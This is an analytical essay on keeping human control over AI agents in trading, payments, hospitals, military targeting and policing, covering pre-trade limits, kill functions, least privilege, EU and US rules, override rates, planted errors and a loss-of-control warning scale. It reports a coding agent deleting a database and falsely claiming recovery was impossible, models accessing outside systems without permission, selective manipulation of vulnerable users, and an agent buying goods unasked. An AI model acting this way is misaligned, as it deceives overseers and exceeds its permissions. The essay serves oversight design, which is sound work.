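If control is relative to a goal, as Chin and colleagues hold, the firms in these simulations still have it, since their programs are making money as intended. The regulator loses control, because its goal is a competitive market and it would find no incriminating messages. The simulations do not show that language models would do the same. However, Adrian warns that fully agentic trading may promote collusion, and that authorities may struggle to detect it because strategies can change quickly and are opaque.

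### How far firms use generative AI

Supervisors say financial firms use generative AI widely in support work but little in decisions that could disrupt a market. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, surveyed its members in 2025. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and appeared to make limited use of it in critical functions.

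Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 52% of financial respondents to a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey said they were actively adopting agents. Financial firms already used them for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. The survey figure does not measure how much money agents control, because a bank with one agent that sorts complaints can count the same as a bank with fifty that execute payments.

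Breeden reported that same month that, in trading, firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In payments, agents had so far mainly recommended purchases that a person then made, though technology companies, payment systems and merchants were working to automate the purchase too. In lending, banks increasingly tell Adrian and his colleagues that generative AI helps loan officers process information and spot patterns. He expects more lending decisions to be automated, and thinks the real test will come in a downturn, when defaults rise and borrowers behave differently from those in the data.

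The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intend to expand their use of advanced AI. The committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

Losses are harder to establish. The best-documented ones from automated trading, such as Knight's, came from conventional software. A loss caused by a language model might not be recorded as involving AI, because many authorities collect reports of operational incidents in general, and the FSB found that those involving AI can be difficult to identify. Authorities know even less about firms acting alike. Only a few of the 28 respondents to the FSB's survey, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, collected data on whether AI was making market movements more correlated.

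### Controls that finance already has

Finance has more experience than the other three settings with machines that act before anyone can review their actions. Its most useful control is the pre-trade limit, a check that rejects an order before it reaches the market if the order is too large, is priced too far from the current price, or would push the firm past its permitted exposure.

US Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires such limits for brokers with direct access to the market. A broker must be able to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset total. It must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

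One of Knight's limits capped the price of an order at 9.5% away from the best price available, but it did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening. A check on single orders was unsuited to this fault anyway, because the error lay in the number of orders, many of which would have looked ordinary individually. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave a router with the ones that entered it, which would have exposed the problem almost at once.

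EU rules on algorithmic trading also require a kill function. An investment firm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some and leave the rest. The function does not undo completed trades, and someone must also stop the system that generates the orders. Cancellation alone would have helped Knight little, because SMARS would have replaced the cancelled orders with new ones.

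In a market-wide halt, American exchanges pause trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. These halts are designed for general panic, and an error like Knight's would not trigger them because it pushed some shares up and others down. They would help more if ten firms were selling on one signal, since people would have time to ask why all the firms were selling. But if nobody changes the models or their instructions during the pause, the selling may resume.

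### Agents that act outside exchanges

Every order on an exchange passes through a single gateway, where a broker or the exchange can check and stop it. An agent that pays invoices or approves loans has no such gateway unless the bank builds one, so some trading controls carry over to payments and credit better than others.

| Control | On an exchange | For an agent that pays or lends |
|---|---|---|
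| Limit on single actions | Rejects an order that is too large or badly priced | Transfers well: the payment system can reject large sums and unknown payees |
| Limit on the total | Stops orders once the firm's exposure is too high | Transfers well, if it covers all the bank's agents together |
| Duplicate check | Compares orders sent with orders received | Transfers to payments that match an invoice, less well to open-ended purchases |
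| Kill function | Cancels all unexecuted orders | Transfers in part: it can cancel pending payments but not completed ones |
| Market-wide halt | Stops trading for everyone | Has no close equivalent |

The limit on total payments is easy to neglect. Suppose a company lets its agent pay up to $10,000 at a time and tells it to "settle anything overdue". The agent misreads a list of quotations as unpaid invoices and makes 60 payments of $8,000. Every payment is within the limit, but the company loses $480,000. A daily cap of $50,000 would have stopped the agent after six payments, at $48,000. The cap has to be enforced in the payment system, where the agent cannot change it. Stopping the agent also means dealing with any payments still in the queue.

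Such limits only prevent a system from doing too much. A lending agent that wrongly refuses sound applicants moves no money and never reaches a cap, so a bank can find the error only by examining refusals. Breeden adds that a person cannot realistically approve everything agents do, so requiring human approval for every action is not a workable alternative.

Adrian expects AI to bring fast automated trading to less liquid assets, including some that firms trade directly with one another. He warns that circuit breakers (automatic trading halts) and kill switches may work less well in these markets because trading is fragmented. If ten firms began selling a bond traded this way on the same signal, one venue could suspend trading while the firms kept selling on other venues or through private deals.

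Breeden has raised the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The authorities could use it selectively only if they knew which model each order came from. The EU rule ties an order to a firm's own algorithm, but two differently named algorithms may use the same language model. Cutting off the model would be quicker, but some of the banks that trade with it may also use it to detect fraud.

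## Limits set before deployment

A bank can cut off a faulty trading model without losing its fraud detection only if it gave the two uses separate access beforehand. Most recovery depends on such earlier choices, because people responding to an incident have only the switches, records and trained staff already in place. Knight Capital had not connected its $2 million account limit to the order system before its crisis, and by the middle of the crisis it was too late to do so.

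In the time test, a limit set in advance can shorten the stopping time or postpone the deadline, as a 30-minute hold would have done for the convoy. It can also make the harmful action impossible, so nobody has to react in time.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues propose a framework for setting such limits. It deals with a model's surroundings, because researchers don't agree on which abilities make a model dangerous, or at what level. The deployer makes three decisions.

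A deployment context combines a use and a setting. An army that uses AI to transcribe old archives runs a different risk from one that uses it for targeting. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and complexity or lack of time would help the failure spread. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

Affordances are the opportunities to act that a system's environment provides, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions determine which of those opportunities the system may use. For example, an agent with access to a social media site might be permitted to read it but not to post.

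For each affordance, the deployer asks whether the task needs it, lists everything it would make possible, and uses permissions to restrict whatever the task does not need. The deployer repeats the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change. Stix and colleagues designed this method for national catastrophes, but it does not depend on that scale.

Permissions need technical enforcement. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible steps, but the agent still bought goods without being asked to. It could not have made the purchase without access to a means of payment.

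### One hospital agent with two sets of limits

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to arrange 60 discharges a day. The agent reads records, updates medication lists, books home visits from a nursing agency and messages patients. The stakes are high because a drug error can cause serious harm within hours and can spread to other systems that copy the record.

To get the agent working quickly, engineers give it a senior doctor's login. One night a faulty data transfer makes it look as if 30 patients have stopped taking their blood thinner. The agent removes the drug from their medication lists, tells the patients not to take it, and books each of them a £200 visit. A pharmacist notices in the morning. She can't tell the agent's changes from the doctor's, and disabling the login would also lock the doctor out.

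Suppose the hospital had given the agent read-only access to the records of patients due to leave that day, and the purchasing system had limited its spending to £1,000 a day. A second person would have to approve any change to a drug, any cancellation, and any message telling a patient to start or stop a treatment. Because the agent couldn't write to the record, a member of staff would enter each approved change.

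| | Broad access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Medication lists | 30 wrong changes | 30 proposals waiting for a pharmacist |
| Messages to patients | 30 sent | None sent |
| Money committed | £6,000 | £1,000 |
| Staff time on an ordinary day | Almost none | 2 hours, at 2 minutes per discharge |

Thirty proposals in one night to stop the same drug are also a sign that something may be wrong, but the pharmacist may still approve them because reviewers often miss errors. An agent with read-only access to records can still mislead a doctor with a wrong summary, and it can disclose those records if it can also send email.

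The two hours are a real drawback, and Stix and colleagues concede that limits make a system less useful. They expect the pressure to loosen limits to grow as models improve, and they warn that advanced models might persuade poorly informed users to grant more access. Tired staff are a more immediate danger. After approving 500 sensible proposals in a row, they will ask the IT department to remove the approval step. The hospital should decide in advance who can agree to that and what evidence they need.

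### What each measure costs

Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. In the hospital, the agent can open the records of patients being discharged today, but not those of all past patients. But if an unusual case depends on earlier treatment in a record it can't open, the agent has to stop and wait for someone to grant access, possibly in the middle of the night.

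An agent should also have its own account and credentials, so that staff can see what it did and cut it off without affecting anyone else. Any helper that the agent delegates work to needs its own account and credentials too, or a suspension may miss it, as happened in the logistics case. Someone has to create these accounts, review them and delete the old ones, and that work grows with every new agent.

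Staged release starts with testing the agent on old cases whose outcomes are known. Next, the agent works alongside staff, but nobody acts on its output. It then handles a few live cases and, if those go well, more. Utah's prescription pilot follows the later part of this pattern. Each stage needs a pass mark, set before the results come in, and a way to return to the previous stage. This process takes time. To be about 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, the hospital needs roughly 3,000 cases without one, or 50 days of discharges. A model update can require restarting the count.

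Where possible, the agent should default to actions that staff can undo, such as saving a draft instead of sending it, or marking a record as inactive instead of deleting it. Holding messages for 30 minutes gives staff a chance to withdraw a bad one, but it also delays every good one. The hospital would therefore have to exempt urgent warnings, and staff would lose the chance to withdraw a mistaken one.

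The Pentagon applies a similar rule to software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance in force since September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions. Other AI-written code must also be reviewed, which limits the time AI can save. Development teams must record which models and versions they used so they can trace later faults.

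The last measure is to avoid using a general model. Relins and Birks want police to prefer a narrow tool wherever feasible, and to record their reasons if they choose a general one. A narrow tool has a measurable error rate, but building one requires labelled data, specialist staff and money, and the tool does only one job. Relins and Birks admit that in many cases no narrow tool will be available.

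One proposal is to treat any system that uses a general-purpose model at any step as general-purpose, however narrowly it is marketed. This is a useful warning that marketing can make a system seem narrower than it is, but the rule is too strict for a model that can only choose among five complaint categories, because that model's errors can also be measured.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes some of these design choices legal duties for high-risk systems. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, spot faults, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

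Article 14 expressly covers systems that provide recommendations for human decisions, but only if their use counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, emergency triage of patients, and police tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence. It does not include share trading, and it is unclear whether it includes programs that only draft police reports. A system on the list can also be exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. A false "he admitted" in a draft police report can decide whether a prosecutor brings charges, even though drafting may look preparatory.

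If the hospital's agent recommends changes to a patient's drugs, it is probably a medical device and, in most such cases, high-risk. An agent that only books visits and orders supplies probably isn't.

Article 14 requires oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", but it sets no minimum time per case, no limit on how many cases one person reviews, and no requirement to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A hospital that gave its pharmacist a stop button and full authority but only 18 seconds to review each letter could argue that it had complied. The article is more specific about one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

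None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses on the list. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July according to The National Law Review, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 does not cover an army's targeting software, however dangerous it is. The Act would apply if a police force adopted the same software.

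### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The closest American equivalent for armed forces is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the directive's central rule, that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

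The government deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, explaining in a 2018 white paper that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. Human judgment here means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander can assess an area, decide to launch, and let the weapon select its own targets. In a note on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) stresses that the rule does not mean such weapons operate with a human in the loop.

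A Pentagon official, however, told CNN that the department maintains in the directive "that a human operator has always been in the loop" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The researchers' reading fits the directive better, since the directive has a separate category for weapons that need no further human intervention once someone has activated them.

The directive is stricter about testing. A weapon must work in realistic conditions and keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get more input from a person. It must be tested again after any change to its operating state, such as through machine learning. This guards against drift better than Utah's agreement does. Senior officials must also approve certain weapons before development and again before use.

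The deputy secretary can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need", though Congress must now be told of any waiver. It is also unclear how often the review takes place. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

The directive exempts systems that are not weapon systems, so it largely excludes decision support. Maven recommended targets and people approved the strikes, so on the usual reading the directive did not require anyone to test whether Maven could detect an outdated entry. Lyngaas reports that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

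*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive should cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, though it also supports more military autonomy, and sooner. It offers two tests that could give different answers for Maven. The first covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude a system whose users approve every strike. The second covers any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might include it.

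### The 2026 revision

The Pentagon may have to choose between such definitions soon. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and no revised text is known to have appeared since.

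The memorandum already applies to more than weapons. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor how a system runs and what it produces, and correct it when necessary. This clearly includes decision support. But the definition doesn't say how soon a correction must be made, so correcting a target list the day after a strike would also count.

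Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on modification would protect a headquarters from an unannounced model update. The rule on disabling means the developer can't disable the system if the deployer fails to act.

The Pentagon has also resisted limits that developers set in advance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions. The argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should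 decide how its army fights is fair, but it would be more persuasive if the government's own limits were specific.

Those limits are also applied unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, a team that leaves monitoring until after deployment may find that the system doesn't record the data the team needs.

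Congress may set firmer rules. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would set requirements for reviewing and verifying AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so it might also apply to AI used for decision support.

### A pause in policing

Rules for police can be just as easy to set aside. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to make arrests or conduct searches based solely on AI output. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any of the policy's requirements, including the prohibitions, if the exception is lawful and the officer first documents the reasons. Under the policy, using AI for transcription or translation doesn't count as relying solely on its output, even though a transcription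 error can create the evidence for an arrest.

Relins and Birks propose a stricter limit. Police would pause all operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks and gathered enough evidence to show how it behaves in them. An independent body would decide when the evidence is sufficient. It could require a new evaluation when a model changes, and it could suspend an approval. No country has a body with all the powers they describe.

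The main argument for setting limits before deployment is that a system becomes very hard to withdraw once a force has paid for it, staff depend on it and ministers have promised savings. Evaluation that begins after deployment will also fall behind new uses, since each one requires only a new prompt.

Delaying deployment also harms people. Relins and Birks accept that the technology could find patterns in large bodies of evidence and flag complex safeguarding concerns. Suppose a search tool cuts the time to examine a seized phone from 20 hours to five, and a force examines 100 phones a month. During a two-year pause, detectives would spend an extra 36,000 hours on this work at public expense, and some victims would wait longer for an arrest. A British government review estimated that fully digitising public services would save more than £45 billion a year, but that figure covers every service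 and far more than generative AI, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a pause in policing.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 Pentagon order on defences against drones. Commanders must weigh the risk of waiting as well as the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If tests show low or manageable risk, officials issue interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues. The order does not concern generative AI, and a drone attack leaves less time than most police work, but the requirement to justify refusals as well as approvals would suit police forces too.

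The harm done by a pause depends on the task. In the one randomised trial of AI-assisted police reports, officers saved no significant time, so forces would lose little by waiting. At clinics in Nairobi, however, clinicians with an AI tool made fewer errors, so withholding a system can also do harm. There is no comparable evidence yet for policing.

During a pause on operational use, police forces could still test models on closed cases. These tests would reveal many errors, but not how a tired officer treats a confidently worded summary in a live investigation, so some limited live use would have to follow. Forces would also have to enforce the pause. Copilot use at West Midlands Police was apparently already unauthorised, and another written ban might not have stopped it.

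The proposal works best if each task has its own pause, which the conditions for ending the pause seem to allow. There is little reason to delay a tool that finds messages on a phone and links each one to the original, provided nobody takes its results as proof that nothing else is there. The case for waiting is much stronger when a model sorts child-protection referrals, because a child whose referral goes to the bottom of the queue may come to harm before anyone reads it. A force should first run the model on old referrals with known outcomes to find out which children the model would have left waiting.

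## Detecting that control is slipping

When a police force tests a model on old child-protection referrals, it already knows what happened to each child. When the model ranks new referrals, the force may wait months to learn whether the ranking was good, and until then it has to rely on indirect signs.

### What a deployer can see

The most basic source of evidence is the action log, which lists what the system read, changed or sent, with the time and account for each action. Sometimes the supplier holds a better record than the deployer. EFF found that when police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to identify the reports they had written with Draft One, the supplier, Axon, exported a list from its internal tracking.

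Complaints are a weak sign that control is slipping, because a patient can't complain about a drug missing from her summary if she doesn't know it's missing. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. A hospital that receives few complaints should check whether patients know how to make one.

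*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists other signs for hospitals to watch: clusters of overrides, IT tickets, near-miss reports and the time staff spend on each output. Senior clinicians would review these weekly or monthly, and again after any incident or software update. Outcomes, such as readmissions or loan defaults, are the most convincing evidence but often arrive late.

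The best warning is a difference between what a system reports and what an independent record shows. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes a coding agent that wiped a company's database in 2025. The agent also created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that recovery was impossible. With a backup log that the agent could not edit, the user could have seen at once that this claim was false. A bank can similarly compare its agent's list of payments with the payment network's statement every evening.

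### What a falling override rate means

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers reject or change, and it depends on what counts as accepting an output. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. The clinicians accepted 58% of the drafts if starting from the draft counts as acceptance, but only 25% (227 messages) if the final message must use more than 10% of the draft's text.

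The larger difficulty is that the override rate depends on both the system and the reviewer. In the invented example below, a pharmacist checks 2,000 proposals a month and overrides only wrong ones. Her override rate falls from 4% in January to 1% in June, which has two possible explanations.

| | January | June, better system | June, less attentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 25 | 100 |
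| Overrides | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 5 | 80 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell whether more or fewer errors are getting through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing at all. But a high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good, because the reviewer may be overturning correct proposals.

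Two inexpensive checks can help the hospital notice if the pharmacist's reviews are becoming less careful. One is to compare her median review time with the time a careful review takes. The other, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, is to have a second person examine a sample of the proposals she approved, since any error she missed will be among her approvals.

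### Planting known errors

The last row of the table distinguishes between the two explanations. The hospital adds 50 proposals it knows are wrong to her queue and counts how many she catches. If she catches 40, she is still paying attention and the system has probably improved. If she catches 10, she is missing most errors.

The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors there were:

real errors ≈ correct overrides ÷ share of planted errors caught

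For June, with 20 real errors caught, the estimated total is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 if the catch rate was 80%, or 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 if it was 20%. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from 20%, but not from 70%.

For years, airports have tested screeners with software that inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. The screener learns at once whether a threat she spotted was planted. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. The paper's experiments suggest that planted targets also help people find rare ones, but they tested visual search, and the result may not carry over to reading prose. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and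 Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the projected images look unrealistic. A screener who recognises the fakes will score higher than her ability to detect real threats justifies.

Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports, can check whether officers read its drafts by inserting silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, that they must remove before submitting the report. Stanley (2024), of the American Civil Liberties Union, reports in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* that most agencies told Axon they wouldn't use the feature. An officer who removes the squirrel sentence might still miss a false "he admitted". A plausible false statement would be a better test, but it could end up in evidence, so the software would have to remove every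 planted statement automatically before anyone could file the report.

Reviewers' confidence does not reliably show whether they are catching defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that triggered no alarm, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

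### How many outputs to check

Planted errors test the reviewer. To test the system, someone has to examine a random sample of its real outputs. If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no error at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one error, this must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

Detecting an error rate of 1% requires checking about 300 outputs, and detecting a rate of 0.1% requires checking about 3,000. At three minutes per output, the checks take about 15 hours and 150 hours respectively.

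These are minimum figures, because the auditor also has to recognise the error. If she misses 70% of errors, as the doctors with the simulated inbox did, she needs to check about 1,000 outputs when the error rate is 1%. Finding one error is also weak evidence of how common errors are. One error in a sample of 300 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

Rare, severe errors take impractically large random samples to detect. If one discharge summary in 10,000 contains a fatal dose, a hospital needs a sample of about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one such error. At 60 discharges a day, it takes 500 days to produce that many. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had reached outside systems without permission. A random sample would have needed about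 55,000 of those runs for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six.

A hospital can instead run an automatic check on every summary, such as one that blocks any dose above a set maximum. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* favours such fixed rules where they exist, even though they cover only a narrow range of errors.

The same paper claims that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample, provided the system's actions are bounded and mostly reversible. Whether that is true depends on how many errors the rushed reviewers miss. At the hospital with 10,000 letters, 100 of them wrong, and 50 hours of reviewers' time, rushing through every letter caught 30 errors, while a careful check of 1,000 letters would catch about seven. The sample gives a much better estimate of the error rate, but it lets more bad letters out unless the rushed reviewers catch fewer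 than 7% of errors.

### Errors in one group of people

An average error rate can hide a fault that affects only some people. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients need an interpreter, and the model's summaries are wrong for 2% of them and for nobody else. The overall error rate is 0.1%, so reviewers would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen summaries to have a 95% chance of finding an error, compared with about 150 if they sampled only patients who need an interpreter.

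A check that finds no errors can mislead in the same way. Only about 15 of 300 randomly chosen, error-free summaries concern patients with interpreters, so the error rate for those patients could still be nearly one in five. Drug-safety specialists already calculate such upper limits separately by age and sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

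Police forces have a specific reason to do the same. Stanley cites studies in which speech recognition was much less accurate for African American dialects. A force that audits 300 reports, nearly all involving speakers of other dialects, learns very little about how often the system gets African American dialects wrong.

Sampling by group works only for groups that someone has thought to check. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research by Williams and others in which language models learned to pick out the 2% of users who were open to manipulation, and behaved properly with everyone else. A random sample of 300 conversations would include about six with such users, and the auditor would not know which ones they were.

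### Seven indicators and a scale from 0 to 5

That experiment is part of the evidence behind IST's warning framework. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed its method from military intelligence, where analysts agree in advance what would signal an attack and then watch for it. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication is documented evidence that it has. The seven indicators are:

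- **Scheming:** covert pursuit of a goal behind an appearance of cooperation, with missing or invented reasoning as a possible sign.
- **Manipulation:** exploitation of vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems.
- **Deception:** systematic creation of false beliefs, by misstatement or omission.
- **Self-preservation:** avoidance of shutdown, correction or replacement, including by hiding errors.
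- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** use of networks, accounts or permissions beyond what the task allows, which can show up as unexpected connections.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competent pursuit of the wrong objective, which looked right in training.
- **Drift:** gradual loss of safe behaviour after deployment.

The warning levels depend on where such behaviour appears and how widely.

| Level | Name | Main criteria |
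|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | High | A consistent pattern across deployments, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
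| 5 | Emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not assign a level to the database deletion, but they find three indicators in it: deception, self-preservation and scheming. They also call it isolated and quickly contained. Its isolation suggests Level 2, but two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3, and three, with concealment and measurable harm, match most of the description of Level 4. The scale does not specify whether a case must meet all the criteria for Level 4 or only some. Level 2 is the most sensible reading because the levels are meant to describe the general state of risk, and one contained incident is not widespread.

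IST seems to read its scale that way too. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), it placed the summer's OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2, although it found three indicators in the worst AISI case.

Counting indicators also requires judging motive. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret the 4,000 fake records as an attempt to hide the deletion. But the agent may have produced them as filler that would pass the database's checks, which would leave deception as the only clear indicator. The company needed to restore its data in either case.

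### Failures that the scale does not register

All seven indicators describe a model's behavior. The Minab strike killed more than 150 people, but on the published evidence it shows none of the indicators and would not move the scale above Level 0. An analyst's correction never reached the target database, and nothing published suggests that a model schemed, deceived anyone or exceeded its permissions.

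None of the framework's indicators measures whether reviewers are still paying attention, although its background material quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Tkeshelashvili herself, in IST's *Q&A* (2026), describes loss of control as "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening".

The scale is still useful for its main purpose of warning governments and developers about dangerous behaviour in general-purpose models, but a low level should not reassure a deployer about its own staff and records. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) grades outcomes instead of behaviour, so its scale would at least register Minab, but probably only as a deviation.

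Deployers can add the missing indicators themselves. The hazard analysis that Barrett and colleagues adapted to AI covers governance failures as well as machine failures. A targeting staff or hospital using it would have reason to track the age of the records in use, the number of unanswered warnings, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

### How long the truth takes to arrive

The longer an error stays hidden, the more people it affects:

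people affected before discovery = cases per day × error rate × days until discovery

A hospital with 60 discharges a day and an error rate of 1% will have harmed about four patients if it discovers the fault after a week, and 54 if it discovers it after 90 days.

A trading firm can detect errors within seconds by continuously comparing its positions with its customers' orders. Errors in lending take much longer to detect, because a bad loan may take years to default and a bank may never learn that an applicant it refused would have repaid.

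A patient may react to a wrong drug within hours, while an incorrect allergy entry can remain in her record for years before it affects a decision. The damage from an air strike is visible the same day, but the reason for it may take months to become known, as it did after Minab.

Criminal cases can take the longest to reveal errors. A false admission in a police report may come to light at trial, on appeal years later, or never if the suspect accepts a plea deal. When outcomes arrive this late, planted errors and random samples are the only evidence a police force will have in time to act.

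### Incident reporting

Existing channels, such as hospitals' near-miss reports and the incident reports that financial authorities collect, may not show whether AI was involved. The public AI Incident Database, which lists the database deletion as incident 1152, can include only cases that become known.

The IAPS policy brief *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* states that the United States has no federal requirement for developers to report on internal models or incidents. Disclosure is therefore uneven. IST found that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI accounts each gave a different level of detail, and it asks what a standard form should contain. The wording of the instructions given to the model would be a good start, since outsiders cannot otherwise tell a model's fault from a badly written prompt.

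Even good reporting can't supply an error rate. Drug regulators advise against calculating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. The same caution applies to AI, because a rise in reports may mean more failures, more use or more willingness to report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly notes that a rise in defects in random samples shows that the work has become harder to oversee only if the amount of checking has stayed the same.

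### Privacy and secrecy

A full log of a medical or police system duplicates very sensitive information, which someone may steal or misuse. Comparing error rates across groups adds to this risk, because a police force has to record speakers' ethnicity or dialect to find out whether its transcripts are less accurate for some groups. A deployer can reduce the risk by logging every action but keeping the full text only for as long as a challenge is likely, and by letting auditors see group data without names. Some risk remains, and an error discovered after the text is deleted will be hard to trace.

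Staff may object that tracking review times and catch rates is a form of surveillance. The objection is reasonable, since a reviewer who fears having a low override rate can raise it by rejecting harmless outputs. Managers will get more accurate figures if they use them first to adjust workloads and training.

Axon defended discarding police drafts partly by arguing that keeping them would create more material to disclose. Stanley replies that defendants need this material for a fair trial and may have a constitutional right to it under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court ruling that prosecutors must hand over evidence favourable to the accused. Discarding the drafts may also cause prosecutors more trouble than keeping them. Stanley adds that if a court finds the disclosure insufficient, it could dismiss charges, and people already convicted might challenge their convictions.

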